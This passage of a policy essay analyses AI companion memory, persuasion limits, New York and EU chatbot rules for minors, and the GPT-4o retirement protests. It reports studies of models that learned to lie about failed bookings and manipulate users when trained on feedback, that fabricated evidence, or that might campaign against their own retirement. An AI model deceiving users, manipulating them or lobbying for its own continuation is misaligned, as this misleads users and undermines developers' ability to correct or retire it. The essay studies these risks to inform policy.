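| Outcome | Memory compared with none | Survey description compared with none | Change per day without memory |
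|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.19* |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.05 | +0.07 | – |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.17* | +0.10 | – |
| Self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.05 | – |
| Disclosures counted in messages | +0.25 (p = 0.052) | Not significant | +0.13* |
| Willingness to take advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* | +0.08* |
| Sense that the AI knew them | +0.67* | +0.79* | – |

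Participants noticed the memory but did not feel closer to the AI because of it. In the group without memory, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points per session (margin of error about −0.03 to +0.09). Even at the top of that range, its effect would have been smaller than the 0.15-point rise that occurred without it. Participants in all three groups also came to see the AI as more competent and useful, at similar rates.

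Akbulut and colleagues attribute the daily rise to repeated exposure. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of memory, because they assigned memory at random but gave everyone the same amount of exposure. Part of the rise could have come from the changing topics or from participants getting used to the questionnaire. Neither possibility affects the comparison between groups, because all of them went through the same five days.

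To measure over-reliance, the researchers had participants list alternative uses for a household object with help from an AI that made some impossible suggestions. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on listing plausible uses. Those whose AI had a memory accepted about as many impossible suggestions as those whose AI had none, but about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average. Accepting plausible suggestions is not over-reliance, though it could still add to an assistant's influence. The difference in plausible suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

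Memory may also have led people to reveal more. Participants' own ratings of how much they disclosed did not differ between groups, but the number of disclosures the researchers counted in the messages rose about 60% faster with memory than without it. This result is also exploratory. If it holds, memory is partly self-reinforcing, because each extra disclosure gives the software more to save.

The memory group was already less willing to take advice on the first day, when its AI had nothing to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI's instructions on how to personalise may explain the gap. Willingness then rose in every group. From the reported trends, the memory group would still have been about 0.26 points below the group without memory on the fifth day, compared with 0.34 on the first. Memory therefore did not make people more willing to take advice within the five days.

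Participants whose AI had memory and those whose AI had none also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose AI used the survey description remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that an AI drawing on a bank of survey data seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. Removing the AI's memory would not have prevented the shift, since it also occurred in the group whose AI had none.

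### What five days cannot show

By the last session, the AI with memory had a summary of only 60 to 80 minutes of conversation. Someone who talks to an assistant for 20 minutes a day accumulates about 120 hours of conversation in a year. Leaving should get harder as that total grows, but the trial could not measure this because participants had no competing assistant to move to. Kirk and colleagues found a similar result after a month, which makes it less likely that five days was too short.

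The AI may also have been less engaging than a commercial companion. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, it sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers instructed all versions not to. This may have removed one way that memory could have strengthened a bond. For example, a companion that remembers a user is lonely might tell them it missed them, which is the kind of behaviour the instructions discouraged.

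Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect size of 0.3, but ended up with about 330. They could have missed smaller effects, or a large effect on a few people. They tested only information participants had stated, not conclusions a model might draw from it, and did not give the AI access to emails or calendars. All the participants were adults, whereas the new rules on memory are mainly meant to protect children.

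### New York's twelve-hour rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill S9051B on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The official text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives a start date of 1 January 2027. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a press report of a June start and an approval memo that might change the date.

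The law prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors. One is the use of information about a user's health, well-being or other "matters personal to the user" that the chatbot acquired from them more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The twelve-hour limit applies even if a child keeps one conversation open for days, and the rule on previous sessions applies even if they start a new conversation after five minutes. However, Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law never defines a session and restricts only the use of this information, not its storage.

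A chatbot may still remember things that are not personal, such as which maths problems a child has finished. It is unclear whether a school essay about the child's family counts as personal. The restriction covers information "acquired from the user", so it is also unclear whether it includes conclusions that software draws about a child.

The definition of a covered chatbot includes general-purpose assistants. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as customer service, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other subjects. An operator may offer the prohibited features to adults only after checking their age, and it may not rely on a user's claim to be an adult. An adult in New York who declines an age check should therefore get an assistant with the same memory limits as a child's.

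Other parts of the law restrict simulated relationships. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or experiences human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not use flattery or emotional appeals, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or encourage a child to keep the conversations secret or withdraw from others. The state attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to these restrictions, and can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

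These rules regulate a chatbot's manner much more closely than California's SB 243, which relies mainly on disclosure and reminders. They also require operators to make difficult judgements. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which could be ordinary encouragement or prohibited flattery.

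### The European proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. The Commission is still gathering feedback, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text before the proposal could become law.

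The proposal would prevent children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social media and video platforms. Children could keep using chatbots, but providers would have to change how the chatbots work. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports a YouGov survey in which 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

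*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the two main requirements. Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Article 14(1)(b) would by default bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's previous interactions, or analysis derived from that information, except where safety requires it. Both would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use.

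The EU's proposed memory rule is broader than New York's because it isn't limited to personal matters. A tutoring chatbot could not carry over a note that a child struggles with fractions unless some exception or setting allowed it. The proposal also covers analysis, including profiles that software has inferred, which New York's wording may miss. The EU's rule on relationships is narrower than New York's because it applies only to features that are likely to create dependency. Roeingh doubts that providers can predict which features will do so, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

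The Commission justifies restricting memory on the grounds that a system that remembers can accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. The concern about sensitive information holds whether or not memory makes people feel closer to the system. The DeepMind trial provides little evidence that memory alone creates attachment, but it didn't include children or test a chatbot that also simulates a relationship.

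### A peanut allergy and a suicidal disclosure

Brinsa reports a hypothetical case from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar containing peanuts. Under New York's law, the allergy is health information from a previous session, and the memory clause has no safety exception, so the chatbot may not be able to use that information to warn the child.

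A chatbot without memory could partly avoid the problem by mentioning common allergens whenever someone asks about food, or by asking whether the child has any allergies. But a general warning is easier to ignore than one about the child's own allergy, and a young child may not know which foods contain peanuts.

The European exception for safety would probably permit the warning, but only software that had already stored a record of the allergy could give it. Because nobody can know in advance which of a child's remarks will matter for safety, a provider that wanted to rely on the exception would have reason to store a great deal and restrict only what reaches the chatbot's replies.

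Suppose instead that a boy tells a chatbot one evening that he has been thinking about killing himself. The next afternoon, he asks for help giving away his game collection. The request looks ordinary on its own, but after the previous night's conversation it could be a warning sign.

New York already requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis center, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025), so the chatbot must respond to the boy's original disclosure. S9051B leaves that law in force but appears to bar the chatbot from using the disclosure the next afternoon, because more than twelve hours have passed. An operator might argue that the duty to detect suicidal thoughts includes considering what the boy said the night before, but the new law has no provision for resolving the conflict.

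Roeingh uses a similar case to explain why the European proposal has a safety exception. But under this exception, a chatbot that asks how someone is feeling after last night also shows that it remembers their most private thoughts. A provider could reduce this effect by storing only a marker that the boy had disclosed a risk. The system could then respond more cautiously and offer crisis support again, without giving the chatbot the details of the conversation. Under New York's wording, even this would probably count as using the information.

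In both cases, the memory that could protect a child is about health, the kind of memory New York restricts most clearly. A narrow safety exception would restore that protection. Judging by the evidence from adults, the exception would add little to the child's closeness to the chatbot, especially if the chatbot did not mention what it remembered.

### What a memory limit removes

If people grow close to an assistant mainly by using it repeatedly, most of that closeness will remain even if its memory is limited. To slow this attachment, a developer would have to reduce how often or how long people talk to the assistant, and S9051B limits neither. In Oberman's model, deleting an adviser's notes also doesn't remove its incentive to make people rely on it.

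A memory limit does make the influence harder to use. With a long memory, the invoice agent that won the network administrator's goodwill could know that this person has administrator rights, has defended it to colleagues and responds well to praise. Without that memory, it would have to learn this again in a single conversation before making a request. The administrator might be just as willing to help, but the agent would be less likely to know whom to ask, or how.

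This protection is incomplete, because any conversation gives the assistant some information about the user. Language models that researchers trained on simulated users learned to recognise the few who were vulnerable and treat them differently. Users may also paste in their own accounts of earlier conversations, as some Claude users did to preserve the assistant's identity.

The effect of a memory limit also depends on where it applies. New York's memory clause governs what a chatbot uses while talking to a child. The company could still keep the conversations, and the clause does not stop someone from searching them for users who are especially attached or easy to persuade. To prevent that, the company would have to delete the records or never make them, which would also leave it with no record of the allergy.

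## Limiting persuasion

An assistant that remembers nothing about a user can still talk them into something within a single conversation. Beth Barnes made some of the earliest policy proposals on this problem in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). The essay considers the harm that persuasive AI might do outside the usual scenarios of a system seeking power. Barnes suspected that the bigger danger might come from systems that are aligned in some narrow sense but whose persuasion still has bad effects. A limit on persuasion fits this concern because it applies whatever the system's goals are.

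### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing someone means telling them what is relevant to their question, whatever they then conclude, while persuading them means trying to change what they believe or do. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

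A pharmacist who tells a customer that two drugs interact is informing them. Advising the customer not to take both is persuasion, and exaggerating the danger to sell a third drug is manipulation. The customer may put the second drug back in all three cases, so the outcome alone doesn't show which one occurred.

A limit on persuasion cannot ban all influence, because an assistant has to inform people to answer their questions, and most useful answers change what someone believes or does. Banning persuasion while allowing information is also hard, because a speaker can persuade by choosing which facts to mention. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses selective facts as an example of why there may be no clear line even between rational and manipulative persuasion. A workable limit therefore has to restrict some persuasion and allow the rest.

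### Four limits and one petition

Developers could restrict how an assistant persuades, by banning deception and the exploitation of people's weaknesses. They could restrict persuasion on certain subjects, such as elections or the AI's own continuation, rights and retirement. They could cap how much its conversations measurably change what people think or do. Or they could bar it from trying to persuade anyone who hasn't asked for its view.

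Suppose a developer plans to retire a model next month, and some users have started a petition to keep it running. A user asks the model whether she should sign. The table shows which replies each limit would allow. The replies' effects on signing are invented, and the cap on these effects is five percentage points.

| Reply | Effect on signing | Limit on means | Limit on subjects | Limit on effect | Limit on unrequested persuasion |
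|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the main reasons on both sides and leaves the choice to her | +6 | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Recommends signing and gives accurate reasons | +14 | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Gives only the true facts that favour signing | +12 | Depends on the wording | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Says falsely that the replacement cannot open her files | +4 | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
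| Gives both sides, then urges her to sign a week later while helping with a recipe | +3 | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

A cap on how much an answer may change people's views bars a balanced answer that happens to change them, but allows a lie that few people believe. The limit on unrequested persuasion doesn't stop the lie either when the lie answers a question the user asked.

Only the limit on subjects bars every attempt to win her signature. It also avoids a problem for any rule about honesty. If the model said it would suffer when switched off, nobody could currently establish whether this was true. A developer can bar the model from campaigning for its own continuation without settling that question.

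### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Limits on how an AI may persuade make most sense if its persuasive power comes from deception or psychological tricks, but the largest study of AI persuasion found that information matters more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies.

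Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of these claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions.

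The researchers gave models personal information, such as a participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and politics, but this added only 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the typical effect. This is more evidence that limiting an assistant's memory would do little to make it less persuasive, though a short profile contains far less information than a year of conversations.

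Training made a larger difference. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about six points to nine, which matched a much larger commercial model. A developer can therefore limit persuasion by never selecting replies for their effect on opinion, but anyone with modest resources can take an open model and select its replies for that effect.

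More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuade people. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive.

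These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed people for longer. The AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One persuasive conversation therefore adds little lasting influence. However, a brief effect can be enough to get someone to sign a petition, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

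### Shorter and slower replies

If persuasive power comes from the volume of information, a developer could restrict that volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested such a restriction by making the AI write as briefly and slowly as elite debaters. Its replies fell from 294 words to 55, with a delay of about 92 seconds before each one, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Under these limits, the AI lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

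The slower AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points, since the restriction removed only 4.2 of roughly 14. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, each by about 12 points out of 100. A tutor or medical assistant under the same restriction would presumably teach people less too. The experiment tested attitudes to policy, and the effect on signing or donating could differ.

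To enforce the restriction, the researchers had to adjust the target length every day, because some models wrote too much and others too little when simply told to keep to a given length.

### Telling the truth selectively

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a ban on falsehood. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it.

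| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction reduced the standard model's power to mislead by about 60% and did not significantly reduce its power to correct. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. These conversations account for part of the improvement.

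When the model did promote the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect. It did this mostly by making true statements that gave a false impression, which psychologists call paltering. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little wrong. The reply in the petition example that gives only the facts favouring signing works the same way, so a ban on false statements also needs to cover misleading selections of true ones.

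An honesty rule would probably reduce persuasion less in the petition case than it did with conspiracy theories. Nearly all of those theories were false, so a model limited to the truth could say little to support them. Whether to keep a model running is more like the political issues in the 2025 experiments, where there were plenty of accurate things to say on either side.

Users cannot be expected to enforce the rule themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. Developers therefore have to build honesty into their models, and their results vary. When Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote, and 3.6% of its claims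 in those conversations were false. The share was 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Banning manipulative techniques

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of an AI with a secret aim, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative techniques. They gave the other no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group of participants used no AI and instead read cards that made a one-sided case.

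A language model then checked the AI's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions changed opinions on policy more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other, so cutting manipulative replies by more than two-thirds had no detectable effect on how well the AI persuaded people.

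People changed their minds less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health supplements. On supplements, the version that wasn't told to manipulate people was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing leanings. A developer who tested a limit only on health questions could badly misjudge how it would work for financial advice.

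Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it disregards a person's ability to decide for themselves. That is a good reason to ban it, but a ban probably wouldn't reduce the assistant's influence over people much, since ordinary argument persuades them about as well as manipulation does.

### Capping the effect

A developer could cap an assistant's measured effect on people without knowing which persuasion techniques work. To measure the effect, the developer could have some people discuss a petition with the assistant and others discuss something unrelated, then compare how many sign. But an assistant writes a new reply each time, so the test would have to measure a whole version of the model rather than the particular reply a user receives. With 1,000 people in each group and about 20% signing, the margin of error for the difference would be around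 3.5 percentage points, which is large if the cap is five points.

The effect of a limit on persuasion depends on whether the developer measures people's attitudes or their actions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies in their petition experiments. The strategies' effect on support for the petitions varied widely, from almost nothing (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25, but all eight raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. A strategy that barely changed opinions could therefore stay under a cap on attitude change and still produce thousands of signatures.

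The strategy based on information about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, but it was still 16.2 points. Any cap low enough to restrain the other strategies would have barred this one too. All eight strategies came from models told to win signatures, so a balanced answer to the user's question would probably have a smaller effect.

Small permitted effects also add up across millions of users. Oberman's model shows that a limit on each message cannot cap the reliance that builds up over many conversations.

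### Waiting to be asked

The petition experiments suggest that the choice of strategy matters less than getting people to talk at all. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and warn that campaigners may struggle to hold people's attention for seven minutes outside a survey. An assistant that someone uses every day already has their attention, an advantage most campaigners lack. Barring the assistant from raising the petition uninvited would remove that advantage.

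The rule protects people less once they ask. Many people who ask about a petition to save a model probably already like the model, and the conversations in the experiments increased signing mainly among existing supporters. The rule would also need to say what counts as asking, since someone who asks whether to sign has invited a recommendation in a way that someone who asks for the model's retirement date has not.

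A strict limit on persuasion would keep an assistant from volunteering things people need to hear. If a user mentions in passing that they have stopped taking their insulin, the assistant should try to persuade them to get medical help straight away. The limit therefore needs an exception for safety, as a limit on memory does.

### Keeping off certain subjects

Limiting the subjects on which an assistant may persuade people is easiest to justify when the assistant or its developer has something to gain. The clearest case is the model's own retirement, and another is a user's decision to switch to a competitor. In the case of retirement, the assistant could still tell a user the retirement date, how to save her files, and where to find the developer's announcement and any petition about it, but it would not tell her what to do.

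Developers have a conflict of interest in writing limits on persuasion. A company that wants to retire an expensive model, for example, has a strong reason to stop that model from arguing against its retirement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns more generally that companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Requiring the assistant to give the main reasons on both sides, and publishing the rule, would make this harder.

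Elections are a harder case. A ban on political persuasion would protect voters from a company that wanted to favour one candidate, but it would also apply to a small charity that used a chatbot to compete with better-funded opponents. The scope of the ban would also be hard to define, because an issue can be political without being about an election. The petitions in the experiments, for example, concerned nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare.

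### Models trained on user feedback

A model can also learn to manipulate users without being asked to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* showed this in 2024, using simulated users and models that are small and old by current standards, mainly Llama-3-8B. In one test, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that it had made the booking, because users who heard about the error tended to give it poor ratings.

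When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Adding conventional safety data didn't reliably prevent harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem.

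OpenAI trained the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025 partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later work has questioned how much sycophancy comes from feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examines 13 versions of models from before and after training on feedback, describes conflicting evidence about whether sycophancy is already present before that training. If it is, a developer would have to do more to prevent it than stop training on user ratings.

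### What the rules require

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

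The article therefore sets one condition on a practice's means and another on its effect, and the practice is illegal only if it meets both. The false claim about the user's files would be deceptive, but an unwanted signature on a petition would rarely count as significant harm. An open and accurate argument would not meet the condition on means, however many people it persuaded.

AI companies' safety frameworks deal mainly with more extreme capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described this threshold as exploratory.

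The *Frontier Safety Framework* classes manipulation as misuse, separate from misalignment, so it is mainly concerned with people who use the model to manipulate others, rather than with a model that gathers support for itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

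OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. The April 2025 revision dropped that category and left persuasion to the company's rules on model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion.

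The companies' rules for everyday behaviour come closer to limiting persuasion. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default and should not steer users towards its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. The spec also forbids the assistant from adopting self-preservation as a goal. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, give balanced information on political questions, and generally not volunteer political opinions.

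An assistant that writes an equally powerful case for each side of every question is even-handed, but it could still change many people's minds. In the petition example, though, the rule against selective emphasis would bar the reply that gives only the facts in favour of signing, which a ban on lying alone would allow.

### Correcting false beliefs

One objection to all these limits is that accurate argument also persuades, so restricting persuasion would stop AI from correcting people's mistakes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with an AI about a conspiracy theory they had chosen reduced people's belief in it by 7.0 and 7.5 points, compared with a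 conversation about something else.

A list of the known facts had a much smaller effect than the conversations, by 5.6 points after the first shooting and 6.5 after the second. Allowing an assistant to state facts but not argue from them would therefore have lost more than 80% of the benefit. The AI could help even when little was known. After the assassination attempt on Trump, it relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources.

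The lasting benefits are less certain. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to hold some conspiratorial beliefs about a second one. The conversations in the Kirk study had no significant effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, though participants scored slightly lower on a general measure of conspiracy belief.

The objection is strongest against a cap on how much the AI may change people's beliefs. A five-point cap would have barred the AI from these conversations and from the larger corrections in the GPT-4o experiments. An honesty rule would have allowed both, since the corrections were about as effective when the AI was told to use only accurate arguments. The objection is weaker against a ban on unrequested persuasion than against a cap, but it still applies, because people seldom ask someone to correct a belief they don't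 know is false.

Correcting people can still add to an assistant's influence. In the first GPT-4o experiment, participants' trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the model argued against their conspiracy theory. An honesty rule would not prevent this, and arguably shouldn't, since people have some reason to trust a source that has corrected their mistakes.

The objection is weakest when the subject is the model's own retirement. A limit on subjects would still let the assistant correct a user who wrongly believes that her files will disappear with the model. She would lose only its opinion on whether to sign the petition, and the organisers can make the case for signing themselves.

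## Resetting, rotating and retiring models

Limits on memory, attachment and persuasion restrict what an assistant does while someone is using it. A developer can also interrupt the relationship by clearing the assistant's record of a user, replacing the model with another, or withdrawing the model from everyone. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o twice, and the protests that followed are the best evidence so far of how such interruptions affect users' loyalty.

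### What each operation clears

A session is one continuous conversation. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation and any stored notes the software has given it. All instances of a model share the same weights. Two people talking to GPT-4o at the same moment are using separate instances. The persona is the character a user meets, with its name, manner and supposed history. It comes partly from the weights and partly from instructions and notes. The product is the service, such as ChatGPT, through which a company offers its models. A company can change the model without changing the product's name.

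| Operation | What it clears | What the company still has | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping the context | The current conversation, from the model's input | Stored notes, weights, product | Feelings, habits and any saved copy of the conversation |
| Deleting stored notes | Facts and summaries from earlier conversations | Weights, the model's usual manner, product | The same, and the option of telling the assistant everything again |
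| Swapping in a different model | The old model's manner, for the users affected | Stored notes unless it deletes them too, the old weights, product | The same, and any instructions that could recreate the persona |
| Retiring a model | Access to the model through a particular service | The weights unless it deletes them, newer models, product | The same, and possibly a grievance |

Resetting, rotating or retiring a model does not directly change a user's attachment to the assistant, but it can weaken that attachment if the assistant no longer recognises the user or sounds different.

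### Why a new copy may inherit the old loyalty

In ordinary use, someone who opens a new conversation every morning gets a new instance each time, but usually thinks of it as the same assistant. If a company replaces the invoice agent from the earlier example with a fresh copy of the same model each month, the network administrator sees the same name and manner and has no reason to trust it less.

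If a different model takes over under the old name, the administrator may feel the same goodwill towards it. Rotation could still reduce the old model's incentive to win people over, provided that nothing those people do after the rotation counts towards its objective, as in Oberman's reset theorem. But the administrator's goodwill remains, and the new model or the company could use it.

Users differ in what they are loyal to. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that many users of AI companions see the companion as separate from the model and platform. They described the language model as a medium through which the companion spoke, and blamed the platform for changes. One wrote that "they" had wiped the companion's memories. Someone who thinks this way sees a reset as something the company has done to a friend, and may become more willing to act on the friend's behalf. Other users identify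 the companion with a particular model. One user with a GPT-4o companion named Rui wrote that without the model, "he's not Rui". Replacing the model would probably break that bond, but it could also provoke a campaign to get the model back.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 451 days during which it was ChatGPT's default model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

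Complaints appeared on Reddit almost at once. Some people had lost a tool they used for work, and others a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models they depended on for their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

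In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. Users started another petition, asking the company to stop substituting other models for GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months, and that free users could not select GPT-4o. The figure therefore understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been as easy to select as its successors. Even so, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, since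 ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. About thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters two weeks later, according to a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). By October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, and another asking OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research had 472. By then the campaigners were asking for less. In July, a coalition had asked OpenAI to publish the weights or, failing that, to promise not to delete them.

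### What the protesters objected to

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai's study of #Keep4o posts, found attachment in about 27% of them and practical dependence in 13%. It covers 1,482 English-language posts from nine days around the first withdrawal, and about 59% of them fitted none of its ten categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few prolific people could have shifted these percentages.

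Lai also examined how people wrote about losing the ability to choose a model. Among posts that mentioned this loss, 27.7% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", but that group contained only 31 posts. Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice.

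Lai concludes that removing the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The posts are consistent with this, but an angry person may use both "forced" and "rights" without one idea having led to the other. If Lai is right, part of the protest came from the way OpenAI withdrew the model, and a developer could avoid that part by leaving people a choice. The model would still have as much influence over them, but that influence would be less visible.

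Wu studied a longer period, using GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. People wrote about keeping access to the model, but also about changes in its behaviour and how OpenAI made its decisions. Many judged that the newer models did not replace what they had lost. The collection includes only posts that used the campaign's hashtag, so it provides little evidence about users who were happy to move on.

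### Consumer feedback or a changed shutdown decision

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, paying users complained, and the company restored it. This can be read as ordinary consumer feedback. Platformer compares the uproar to those that used to follow changes to Facebook, and notes that some users also missed o3, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's explanation fits this reading. The company says subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

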